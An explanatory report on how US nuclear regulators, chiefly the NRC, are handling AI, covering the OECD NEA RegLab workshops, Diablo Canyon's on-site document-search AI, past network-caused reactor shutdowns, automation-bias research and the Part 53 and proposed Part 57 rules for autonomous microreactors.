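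The first full round took place in 2025, and about 30 people met in Toronto that October. Seven countries took part, including the United States. The case was an AI that monitors real-time data from many sensors "to identify inconsistencies in system behaviour", as quoted in OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. It was meant to detect faults early, manage the plant's changing risk, schedule maintenance by risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

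The last of these aims changes the system's role. A monitor that only gives early warnings can do little harm by missing something, as long as the existing alarms remain. But suppose a plant stays 2% below a power limit to allow for measurement error, and the company cuts that to 1% because the AI indicates that the sensors are accurate. If the AI is wrong, the plant has lost half its margin, even though the AI never operated anything. The project's participants responded to this aim by insisting on diverse and redundant barriers, according to *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026).

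Participants wrote a mock case for the system covering safety, security, safeguards (the controls that keep nuclear material out of weapons) and environmental protection, and examined it over two workshops. In their report, published in 2026, they wanted an AI to "show its working" with reasons that an auditor could check, but concluded that an explanation is not enough where the safety stakes are high. That seems right, since a clear explanation of one decision is little evidence of how often the system will be wrong. They proposed, much as the 2024 paper had, that a rule-based layer or a physics model corroborate the AI's output, or that the AI only supplement a conventional analysis. Tight boundaries would keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on.

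They also found that plant data, however plentiful, counts as evidence only after someone independent has verified it, traced where it came from, and checked that it represents the conditions that matter. Participants worried that giving regulators live access to the same data could shift legal responsibility, because a regulator who can see a fault developing might share the blame for it.

The group found that agreed standards were the main thing missing. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists the work the group recommended, including standards for verifying and validating AI, practical boundaries for its use, and ways to handle the remaining risk through defense in depth. Nuclear News also mentions standards for uncertainty. These gaps are in the same area as the missing failure probability that the three regulators had described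 a year and a half earlier.

The second round went further, considering AI agents that plan maintenance, both under human supervision and fully autonomously. About 40 people from eight countries attended it in Jeju, Korea, in May 2026. According to OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026), a public report on the meeting will follow, and a third round on remote operations is planned for later in the year.

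### Should AI have its own nuclear rule?

There is a reasonable case for a rule on AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* points out that the regulatory framework does not explicitly address AI or autonomous control, so the first company to propose either has to guess what the NRC will accept. The three regulators doubted that AI standards specific to nuclear power would arrive soon, and judged existing standards insufficient where the consequences are high. A rule could specify which functions AI may perform and what evidence its owner must supply, and unlike guidance, it would bind companies.

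The NRC says its requirements apply to functions, whatever technology performs them. An AI runs on a digital platform, so it must meet the requirements for digital instrumentation and control, as Oak Ridge also noted. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who led much of this work, said in early 2025 that the regulations "are fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

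Britain's nuclear regulator reached a similar view after working with industry for seven months on two uses of image-reading AI. It found the country's outcome-focused framework well suited to the technology, but added that this was not a formal regulatory position (ONR, 2026).

Southwest Research Institute recommended new general guides, and it did not ask for a rule either. The guides would cover problems that cut across the 71 documents: data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and evidence for AI-made calculations. The institute also suggested a pilot program and a review of how other federal agencies handle the same questions. An NRC working group then considered nine ways to act on the advice. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the group preferred five kinds of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for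 all AI. Its four least preferred options were new rulemaking, revising the guides one by one, relying on general AI standards, and doing nothing. As reasons, the group cited the uses it knew of and the immaturity of the technology in the nuclear sector.

The industry had not been pressing for a rule. At the NRC's September 2024 workshop, the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted a flexible framework, and other companies asked for regulatory sandboxes for safety-related AI, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

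The working group was probably right about rulemaking, at least for now, because a rule cannot supply a measurement that nobody knows how to make. If the NRC wrote a rule for high-consequence functions now, it would have to exclude AI, demand a failure rate that no company could demonstrate, or require the conventional limits that companies can already propose. But Dennis conceded that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete. For now, companies can meet with the NRC and share drafts before applying, which suits a large company that can afford a long process better than a small one.

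### The NRC's work in 2026 and the new label

In November 2025, NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed further development of the regulatory framework among the agency's plans for the following 12 months. The main research behind this work is a tabletop exercise with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories, in which researchers do a preliminary safety analysis of machine learning that monitors equipment condition. Dennis expected the exercise to produce a research information letter with ways to evaluate a variety of uses. NRC uses these letters to pass research results to the staff who review applications. The team presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, and a seventh workshop followed on September 15.

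Research on autonomy is harder to follow. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, completed in August 2025 and published in May 2026, describes proposals with French and German counterparts to apply AI to records of plant events and to develop principles for AI-enabled autonomy. The second proposal was due to be settled during 2025. By November 2026, the NRC's account of the collaboration described only language processing.

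The NRC's summary of accomplishments, updated at the end of October 2026, listed a steering committee, the September workshop and the 2025 strategic plan, but no new AI guidance for reactor owners. By then the agency had also begun replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, following Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, some of its material may keep the old term during the transition.

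The NRC applies its new name for AI, SI, to a program that helps plan inspections and to one that sorts event reports, though the name suggests machines that surpass people. It also describes the 2024 three-country paper as principles for using SI, although the paper's title and text refer to AI and the British regulator still uses that term. A company preparing an application will mostly just need to search for both names. It will also need to read abbreviations carefully, since SI already stands for safety injection at many American reactors.

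## Diablo Canyon and AI outside the safety classification

In November 2024, a month after the NRC released its gap assessment, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced that it would install generative AI, software that writes text in response to questions, at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) describes it as the first on-site generative AI system at a US nuclear plant. The software searches documents and controls no equipment, so most of the requirements covered so far do not apply to it.

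### A search tool for nine million documents

Diablo Canyon has about 9,000 procedures and 9 million stored documents, according to Reuters' *California's only nuclear plant to use AI*. PG&E chose Neutron Enterprise, a product of the startup Atomic Canyon from nearby San Luis Obispo, to search them. Atomic Canyon trained its models on about 53 million pages of public NRC records, using a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

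The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) describes them as embedding models. Such a model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts a worker's question the same way and retrieves the closest passages, so a search for "scram" can find a report that mentions only a reactor trip. A generative model then writes a short summary of the results. Basing the summary on retrieved documents makes invented answers less likely, but the search can still miss a relevant document and the summary can be wrong.

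Neutron runs on eight Nvidia processors at the plant, without cloud access, so that internal documents stay on site. It summarizes procedures but does not change them. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, likened it to a copilot and said it was not a decision-maker. PG&E set that limit itself. Connecting Neutron to plant equipment would trigger the cyber security rule and the tests for plant changes in 10 CFR 50.59.

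The first users could search only public regulatory records. PG&E began a wider rollout in July 2025, and all 1,300 workers had access by that fall, according to Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026).

Zawalick told The Markup that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching for records, or the work of seven or eight full-time employees. Zawalick also gave Business Insider the example of a safety valve investigation, for which a team of 12 would typically have needed about 180 days to gather the documents but could do so in 40 with Neutron. Twelve people working full time for 180 calendar days would use about 12,000 hours, most of the plant's yearly total for all searches. The team was therefore probably working part time, and the labor saved would be much smaller than the shorter schedule suggests. This is also a single case reported by the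 software's buyer.

### What the NRC and California did

Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that the company had briefed the NRC on its plans but had no official relationship with the agency. Zawalick met the NRC's AI working group in late 2024 and did not discuss AI rules with the agency again in the following months. In November 2024, the NRC's inspector general listed planning for AI's effect on nuclear safety and security as one of the agency's nine major challenges.

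Steve Saunders, in Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, mocked the NRC for claiming that its existing rules were sufficient while admitting it had none for AI. The two statements are compatible because the NRC's rules apply to functions rather than to particular technologies. Saunders also counted Diablo Canyon among four US reactors using AI in "live operational environments", a misleading description of the plant's document search.

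State lawmakers mostly welcomed a tool this limited. Scott Wiener, a state senator whose AI safety bill the governor had vetoed, supported it but wanted the government to be able to set standards for AI in places like nuclear plants. Dawn Addis, who represents the area in the State Assembly, was more doubtful and asked for guardrails. State lawmakers have limited power to impose them. In 1983, in PG&E's case against California, the Supreme Court held that the federal government regulates the radiological safety of nuclear plants, while states decide whether they need the power and what it may cost. California can therefore close Diablo Canyon even if the NRC licenses it to keep running. Four months after the NRC renewed the plant's licenses, state law still set retirement dates of 2029 and 2030, and the American Nuclear Society's *Extending Operations of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026)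 urged legislators to change them. A state law regulating how AI may affect reactor safety would be much more vulnerable in court.

California has an advisory body, the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, which learned of the project from news reports. After two visits, it had no safety concerns. In February 2026 the committee's consultant, Richard McWhorter, recommended frequent reviews of PG&E's use of AI because it could affect safety, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026).

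### From searching to troubleshooting

Industry groups have since worked with Atomic Canyon on a version for all US plants, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which became available in August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two tools, one that answers questions from industry documents and one that finds reports of past events at other plants. By October, the operators of most of the country's 94 reactors had accepted a vendor's offer of AI, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The article emphasizes that such tools "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

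Robert Austin of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which manages the NIVA project, told an NRC symposium in March 2026 that a third NIVA tool, for troubleshooting, would draft "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) scheduled the tool for the second quarter, but it was still in development in August. On the NRC's notional scale, a document search is Level 1, while a plan for repairing a pump is Level 2 because the plan recommends an action that could affect safety.

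Another vendor, the startup Nuclearn, already offers AI help with equipment problems. GPS Daily's *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* reports that the company's model solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant in under four hours by combining 20 years of records. These pumps supply backup water to remove the reactor's heat if the normal supply fails. One success chosen by a vendor does not show how often the model identifies the wrong part as faulty.

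*AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports that Southern Nuclear's employees have built their own AI agents for maintenance and performance reviews, with thousands of documented uses. That figure measures adoption and is little evidence of whether the advice was good.

Plants also want to automate the screening of problem reports. Workers report anything from a burned-out lamp to a cracked pipe, and staff at most plants sort the reports by hand, which takes a lot of labor. EPRI has published guidance on using machine learning for this. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of these models because few reports are serious. If 80 of a plant's 8,000 reports a year concern a serious problem, a model that labels every report minor is 99% accurate but catches none of the 80. The share of serious reports a model catches is a better measure, and to estimate it a plant has to keep reviewing a sample of the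 reports the model marked as minor.

### What the classification settles

Appendix B to Part 50 contains 18 quality-assurance criteria, which cover design, purchasing, testing, records and the correction of problems. They apply to activities that affect safety-related functions. A company can buy software that doesn't affect those functions, such as a turbine controller or a document search tool, without requiring its developer to meet the criteria. It can also replace that software at any time, subject to other rules.

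Work that people do with the software can still fall under Appendix B. Criterion III requires independent verification of safety-related designs, so if an engineer uses an AI summary to redesign a safety-related pump, the design needs the same verification as if the engineer had used paper records. Criterion XVI requires companies to identify and correct conditions adverse to quality. If a screening model marks a crack in a safety valve as minor and nobody repairs it, the company has violated the criterion, even though Appendix B did not apply to the model. The company therefore has good reason to check the model's decisions, but the NRC would probably learn that a model was weak only after the model had missed a problem.

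Non-safety controllers that affect the reactor are also subject to 10 CFR 50.54(j). Under this rule, anyone operating equipment other than the reactor's controls must have the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls if doing so may affect reactor power. Conventional feedwater controllers already run by themselves once an operator has put them in automatic mode. A trained model could probably run a feedwater valve on the same terms if it was on site and met the cyber security and plant-change rules. This is the closest thing to a lawful path for closed-loop AI at an operating reactor.

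### Relaxed treatment for low-risk safety equipment

Since 2004, 10 CFR 50.69 has allowed looser requirements for some safety-related equipment too. A company that obtains a license amendment may sort its equipment by importance to risk as well as by legal class.

| | High safety significance | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | All existing requirements apply | Appendix B and several other special requirements no longer apply |
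| Not safety-related | The company must make sure that the equipment performs as the risk analysis assumes | Ordinary commercial treatment |

The sorting uses the plant's probabilistic risk assessment and a panel of experts. In the industry's standard method, one test measures how much the frequency of core damage would rise if the item always failed. If the expected rate is 10 core damage events per million years of operation, and 15 with the item always failed, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 2 would make the item safety-significant. Another test measures the share of today's risk that comes from the item's failures, with a threshold of 0.5%.

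The first test can handle AI because it assumes that the item fails, but the second needs a failure probability. Both tests are better at representing equipment that fails to work than equipment that does something harmful, and software can do either. A defect in a model shared by a dozen low-risk devices could also disable them all, even though each device had passed the tests individually.

The company must still have reasonable confidence that low-significance safety equipment would work in a design-basis accident, and 10 CFR 50.59 still applies to changes in its design. A model that controls a fan in a safety-related equipment room might qualify as low-significance, but one that performs a reactor trip function would not.

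### Browns Ferry, 2006

Non-safety equipment can force a reactor to shut down. Browns Ferry, in Alabama, has boiling water reactors, in which recirculation pumps push water through the core. Faster flow sweeps away steam bubbles and raises the reactor's power, so operators adjust power by changing the pumps' speed. At Unit 3, electronic drives set that speed, and neither the pumps nor the drives were safety-related.

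On August 19, 2006, the controllers of both drives stopped responding and both pumps stopped. The reactor was at 40% power (NRC, 2007). With so little flow for that power, conditions in a boiling water reactor's core can become unstable. The operators manually scrammed the reactor, as plant procedures required.

A controller for the plant's water purification system had failed at the same time. All these controllers were on one Ethernet network, where every device had to read each broadcast message, even those meant for others. NRC's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) attributes the drive failure to excessive traffic, which the plant's tests confirmed could lock up the controllers. The purification controller may have flooded the network as it failed, or something else may have disabled all the controllers. The NRC never established the source, though it ruled out a cyber attack because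 the network had no outside connection.

The plant disconnected the drives and later put firewalls in front of the controllers. All safety systems had worked. The *Case Profile* from Tofino Security, which sells network protection, estimates that the shutdown lasted two days and cost $600,000 in revenue.

Two pumps with separate drives failed together because they shared a network, much as identical trip channels can fail together through shared software. An AI that only monitors equipment could cause the same problem by requesting data from the devices too often, which would add traffic to the network. Engineers can prevent this by giving the AI a copy of the data instead of access to the devices.

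### Hatch, 2008

On March 7, 2008, an engineer updated the software on a computer at the Hatch plant in Georgia. The computer was on the plant's business network and monitored chemical and diagnostic data (Krebs, 2008, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*). When it restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water level of the reservoirs that cool the fuel, and they automatically shut down Unit 2. The unit was offline for 48 hours.

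Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, said the emergency systems had worked as designed and the plant had never been in danger, as Krebs also reported. The company then physically disconnected the business systems from the control systems, according to Media Monarchy's *software update brings down nuclear power plant* (2008).

The cyber security rule came a year later. The one-way links that plants now use would have blocked the reset at Hatch, which traveled from the business network into the plant, but not the traffic at Browns Ferry, which came from inside. An AI on a business computer today is therefore unlikely to cause a failure like the one at Hatch, but one installed on the plant's own network could cause a failure like the one at Browns Ferry.

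Both incidents caused an unnecessary shutdown. Two incidents are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that a device's legal class does not indicate how much disruption it can cause.

### When people follow wrong advice

Advisory software can also affect a reactor through the people who act on its advice. Military policy has a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets, on the assumption that a person still makes the decision.

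Lauderdale considered Neutron low-risk partly because workers can go back to the old way of searching if it fails to find something. That works when the search finds nothing, but if Neutron returns a plausible procedure and misses a newer revision, the worker has no reason to keep looking.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice over other evidence. The best-known experiments come from aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simplified flying task. Some also had a computer aid, which was usually right, while the others had only the gauges, which were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of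 the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

Professionals did no better in one case. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a simulator study of 25 airline pilots. During one flight, an automated message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator never showed. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors.

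A reactor control room has a crew, written procedures and many independent instruments, which should help operators catch bad advice from software. But Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person teams in a similar task followed bad advice as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong actions but not the number of missed events. Reactor operators train far longer than these volunteers and answer to the NRC for their licenses, so the percentages probably do not carry over. The direction of the effect may well carry over, particularly for missed events, because an operator who gets no warning has no advice to question.

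### The case for better information

Operators without good information make serious errors too. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A control room light suggested the valve had closed, because it showed the signal sent to the valve and not the valve's position. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Software that compared the readings and named a leak as the likely cause might have prevented this.

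Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory are designing a tool that links an existing diagnostic program to generative AI, which explains the diagnosis in plain language so that operators can find problems faster, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. Keeping the diagnosis separate from the explanation is sensible because engineers can test the diagnostic program by itself. But a fluent explanation may make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

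The student experiment supports both sides, because the students with an aid did better than the others when it worked properly. Whether an aid reduces errors overall depends on how often it is wrong. Let u be the error rate without the aid, a the rate when the aid is right, w the rate when it is wrong or silent, and e the share of events in which it is wrong or silent. The aid helps if

e < (u − a) / (w − a).

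In the experiment, participants working without the aid missed 3% of the events it did not report, and those using it missed 41%. If people using the aid missed 1% of events when it was right, it would reduce misses overall only if it were wrong or silent in fewer than 5% of events.

An assistant could easily meet that standard over a year of ordinary maintenance problems and still fail it in an accident, because accidents are the events least like its training data. A plant that adopted the assistant might see its overall error rate fall while its operators became worse at handling the rare events that matter most, and the plant's records would show only the improvement.

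Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are building AI into the simulators used to train operators, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*. Instructors could have the assistant give a wrong diagnosis during a simulated accident, without warning crews, and count how many follow it. The results would give the plant a measured value of w for its own operators, but the assistant's error rate in a real accident would remain unknown.

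## Microreactors designed to run with few or no operators

Software may advise the operators of a US power reactor but cannot replace them. NRC rules set a minimum crew for each shift. At a large plant, that crew costs little relative to the electricity the plant produces, but it would be a heavy expense for a microreactor, which is small enough to build in a factory and might supply 5 megawatts to a mine or a remote town. Developers want to run microreactors remotely or with very few staff. In 2026 the NRC completed one rule that makes this easier and proposed another that would go further.

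### The crew at an existing plant

10 CFR 50.54 reserves a reactor's controls for licensed operators and requires one of them to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. It also sets the size of the crew. A plant with a single reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site while it runs, and a senior operator must always be in the control room.

Keeping one position filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so a crew of four means about 20 employees. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $4 million. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running all year, that adds about 46 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. For a 5-megawatt reactor, it adds about $91, which could be more than the power is worth. If one crew could watch 20 of the small reactors, the added cost would fall below $5.

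Part 55 governs operators' licenses and applies to "any individual who manipulates the controls" of a licensed reactor, according to the text reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Scope*. An AI is not an individual, so it cannot hold a license, but this leaves open whether software may move the controls. ORNL's report on autonomous control (2018) treated staffing, manipulation of the controls and operator licensing as separate topics. Conventional controllers at many plants already move control rods within limits after an operator selects automatic mode. It would be harder to describe a model that initiates power changes on its own as the operator's tool, and the operator would have to stay in the control room either way.

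A company can ask for an exemption from the required crew size. The NRC accepted a plan from the reactor developer NuScale for three operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. But exemptions are slow to obtain, and each applies to a particular design.

### Part 53 and plants that do not rely on people

Part 53, which took effect on April 29, 2026, gives new commercial plants an alternative to the older licensing rules. The NRC published it on March 30 as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (91 FR 15696). It has its own staffing requirements, which depend on whether the plant needs people to keep an accident under control.

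A plant that does not need them is called a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". The criteria are in *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The plant must meet its safety criteria "without reliance upon human action for credited event mitigation", and its risk assessment must support this. No function needed for safety may depend on a person. No credible human error may be able to disable the safety features, and the layers of protection must not depend on important human actions.

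Under these criteria, a plant may rely on software but not on people. It could qualify because its core cools itself, or because automatic equipment starts the pumps so reliably that nobody has to step in. In the second case, a software fault would matter as much as it does at a large reactor.

A self-reliant plant still has operators, but they are "generally licensed", meaning they hold their licenses under the rule itself by completing an NRC-approved training and examination program, without each applying to the agency. The company reports their names once a year. CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* lists what they must be able to do, including evaluating emergency conditions and starting a shutdown.

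Under Part 53, the company proposes a staffing plan rather than meeting a fixed crew requirement, and the NRC approves the plan with the operating license. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires a self-reliant plant to have enough staff "to continually monitor the operations of fueled reactors", with someone responsible at all times. Every Part 53 plant must also give its operators "the capability of immediately initiating a reactor shutdown from their location".

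The words "from their location" could cover operators who are somewhere else. The staffing provisions neither authorize nor prohibit remote operation, so a company would have to persuade the NRC that its arrangement satisfies them. The regulation also requires an on-call engineer or scientist with a degree or a professional engineer's license, so an AI could help that person but could not fill the position.

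The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines automation as "a device or system that accomplishes (partially or fully) a function or task", which is broad enough to include a neural network. The applicant must describe how it divides safety functions among people, automation, safety equipment and the plant's own physics, but the rule does not reserve any of those functions for people. The usual burden of proof would still apply to a trained model.

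### Letting outside signals change reactor power

Part 53 gives software its clearest new authority in load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. The existing rules in 50.54 do not allow this, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). An existing reactor therefore cannot follow the automatic generation control signals that grid operators send to other plants.

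Part 53 permits load following if at least one safeguard is "immediately capable of refusing demands" that could challenge safe operation. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* lists three acceptable safeguards: an automatic protection system with extra-cautious set points, "an automated control system", and a licensed operator.

An AI that manages a data center could request another half megawatt from a nearby reactor whenever the center's workload rises, since the rule does not restrict who or what sends the request. If the reactor is too hot, the plant's control system rejects the request, and the operator may learn of it only afterwards. The rule's wording would even allow a learned model to make that decision, although a company would find it far easier to justify fixed limits on power, temperature and rate of change.

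An autonomous AI could lawfully influence a reactor's power this way, by requesting changes from outside the plant within limits that other equipment enforces. People still have a role, because only licensed operators may manipulate the controls directly and the staffing plan must provide for continual monitoring. No plant has used this path yet, since the rule is only months old.

### Part 57 and the September proposal

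Part 57, a separate framework for microreactors and similar low-risk designs, is still a proposal. The NRC took comments on it until June 15, 2026, according to the agency's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026). It was not final by October 28, when gHale reported that the NRC had completed its first major reactor rule under Executive Order 14300, a rule on the use of federal test data.

To use the proposed Part 57, a reactor would have to meet two limits, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, an analysis by a research group that favors nuclear power. A worst-case accident could expose nobody outside the site to more than 1 rem, and the reactor could hold at most 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The NRC chose not to limit power. The fuel limit would admit NuScale's and X-energy's reactors, which produce roughly 80 megawatts each, so the proposal would cover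 much more than microreactors. At the NRC's May meeting, one participant cited a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that also raised concerns about the proposal's breadth.

According to the NRC's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include "design features and operational programs enabling off site or autonomous operation", which Part 53 does not explicitly address. Power Magazine reported that a single licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. Devanney's commentary on the proposed text, *Part 57*, cites section 57.60 on remote operation and concludes that a plant could in theory have no staff on site if the NRC approved. Like Part 53, the proposal would allow generally licensed operators at plants whose safety does not depend on them.

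Other parts of the proposal would make it easier to use AI. Companies could follow an industry quality-assurance program instead of Appendix B and make more changes without a license amendment. The NRC would send inspectors for particular tasks instead of stationing one at the site. Each change is reasonable for a reactor that can do little harm, but together they would remove much of the review a learned controller would face at a large plant. The NRC would then depend heavily on the original finding that the reactor is low-risk.

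In September 2026 the NRC also proposed a general overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight (docket NRC-2025-1138) that would allow more flexibility in control-room staffing. The changes would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). This proposal was also not final in late October. Unless the NRC adopts it, an existing plant needs the full crew or an exemption.

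| | Existing plants | Part 53, self-reliant plants | Part 57, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Final, in force since April 29, 2026 | Not final by late October 2026 |
| Crew | Minimum numbers in the rule | Company's plan, with NRC approval | Possibly one operator for a fleet |
| Place of work | At the controls | Wherever the operator can monitor the reactor and shut it down, if the NRC accepts the plan | Off site, if the NRC accepts the design |
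| Load following | Not allowed | Allowed with a means of refusing unsafe demands | Allowed |

### What would run an unattended reactor

Westinghouse's eVinci is one of the designs meant to run with few or no operators. It would produce about 5 megawatts of electricity and run for eight years or more without refueling. Sealed tubes called heat pipes, rather than pumped coolant, carry heat out of the core. Sodium boils at the hot end of each tube, condenses at the cooler end and flows back. Drums around the core, each with neutron-absorbing material on one side, turn to raise or lower the power.

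Microreactors rely on physical effects for some of the control and cooling that operators and pumps provide in other plants. The chain reaction weakens as the core warms, so the power tends to settle at the rate at which heat leaves. After a shutdown, radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, producing about 1% of full power an hour later. In eVinci, whose core produces about 15 megawatts of heat, that is about 150 kilowatts, which can escape through the reactor's casing to the surrounding air. A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would have to get rid of about 30 megawatts, which is why large plants need emergency cooling.

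The automation would turn the drums to match demand and shut the reactor down when readings pass their limits. At Westinghouse's request, the NRC approved the company's Advanced Logic System Version 2 for such functions. The system's logic is fixed because it runs on gate arrays, the same kind of configurable chip used in Oconee's new feedwater equipment. The approval covers only the control platform, and a later license application would have to address staffing and remote operation. Under Part 53, people at a remote center would have to be able to stop the reactor immediately, whatever the automation was doing.

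A developer also has to prove that the physics works as described. In January 2022 the NRC denied an application from Oklo, another microreactor company, for the Aurora, a very small reactor whose safety case relied heavily on its simplicity. Oklo's application was denied because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents or which equipment was important to safety.

### Learned control has not gone as far

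Research reactors have long used fixed logic. In the 1980s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let a computer change the power of the university's reactor, but allowed it to withdraw a control rod only when reversing the rod could still stop the rise in power before it overshot the target. The rule limited how much reactivity, a measure of how far a chain reaction is from holding steady, the computer could add. Such a rule could constrain a learned controller just as well, because it works no matter which program proposes the move.

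Researchers have been more cautious in experiments with learned models. In 2022, Idaho National Laboratory used machine learning to forecast the temperature of a single heat pipe and let software adjust the equipment when the forecast passed a limit. The test used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Unlike a heater, a reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down, and its power changes as it warms. The test therefore supports the forecasting method but is weak evidence that the method could control a core.

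Engineers at Purdue University have trained models to predict the power of the university's research reactor, using data from its fully digital instruments. The models only monitor the reactor, so a wrong prediction does not move any equipment.

A university that wanted a learned model to move the rods would need a licensed operator at the controls, because Part 55 also covers research reactors. It would also keep the conventional trip. The experiment could be quite safe with those protections, but its results would be harder to apply elsewhere. Purdue's reactor runs at about 10 kilowatts, too little to heat its fuel much, so a model trained there would learn almost nothing about the temperature effects that dominate in a power reactor.

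### Does safe physics make the software unimportant?

Developers have a good argument for worrying less about software in these reactors. According to Power Magazine, a Part 57 applicant could analyze the worst imaginable accident instead of many possible ones. If the dose from even that accident stays below 1 rem, nobody needs to know the control software's failure rate, which regulators cannot calculate for AI. The Breakthrough Institute adds that staffing rules written for large sites may not provide meaningful protection at such a plant.

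The argument depends on whether the worst accident in the analysis includes the worst thing the software can do. Suppose a faulty controller turns the drums the wrong way, slowly, while heat leaves the core at an unchanged rate. The core warms until the lost reactivity balances what the drums added:

temperature rise ≈ reactivity added ÷ reactivity lost per degree.

Reactor engineers measure reactivity in units of one hundred-thousandth. If the control drums add 300 units and each degree of warming removes 3, the core settles about 100 degrees hotter. If the drums can add 3,000 units, the same calculation gives 1,000 degrees, and the fuel or heat pipes may fail long before that. Moving the drums quickly could be worse because the power would overshoot before the heat spread. A mechanical stop can limit the drums to 300 units whatever the software does. The choice of software then matters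 little for radiation safety, though it can matter a great deal in a reactor without such a stop.

Security is harder to settle in this way because an accident analysis normally starts with a failure, while an attacker can combine several actions, such as moving the drums while sending false readings to the remote operator. Part 53 plants need a cyber security program under 10 CFR 73.110 or 73.54, according to the NRC's draft guide *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*. The requirements under Part 57 are less clear. At the May meeting, a participant asked whether cyber protections would remain, given that the proposal had no alternative standard, and the NRC's meeting summary records no answer. Remote operation also needs a connection that carries commands into the plant, which existing plants use one-way links to prevent.

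Identical reactors can also receive the same faulty update, as could large plants running the same model, and the NRC wants companies to license many copies of one design in a single application. Another participant at the meeting asked whether the 1-rem limit applies to each reactor separately or to a connected group. The NRC's draft guidance would have applicants consider accidents at several independent units. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) objected, and complained more generally that the guidance contained requirements missing from the rule. Its objection is reasonable for reactors hundreds of miles apart, because their radiation doses would not combine, but less so for adjacent reactors if one update can damage them all.

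A shared fault would also overwhelm the people responding to it. Suppose one operator watches 50 reactors, and each needs two hours of attention once a month. If the problems are unrelated, two reactors need help at once less than 1% of the time. If an update causes the same problem in every reactor, the operator faces 100 hours of work at once. A staffing plan based on the average workload would not account for this, so the NRC should ask how many people the company could call in when the whole fleet has a problem.

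The link to the operator can fail too. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Two such connections that fail independently would both be down at once for about 30 seconds a year, but one storm can cut both. During an outage, nobody at the remote center can monitor the reactor or stop it, and Part 53 requires operators to be able to do both.

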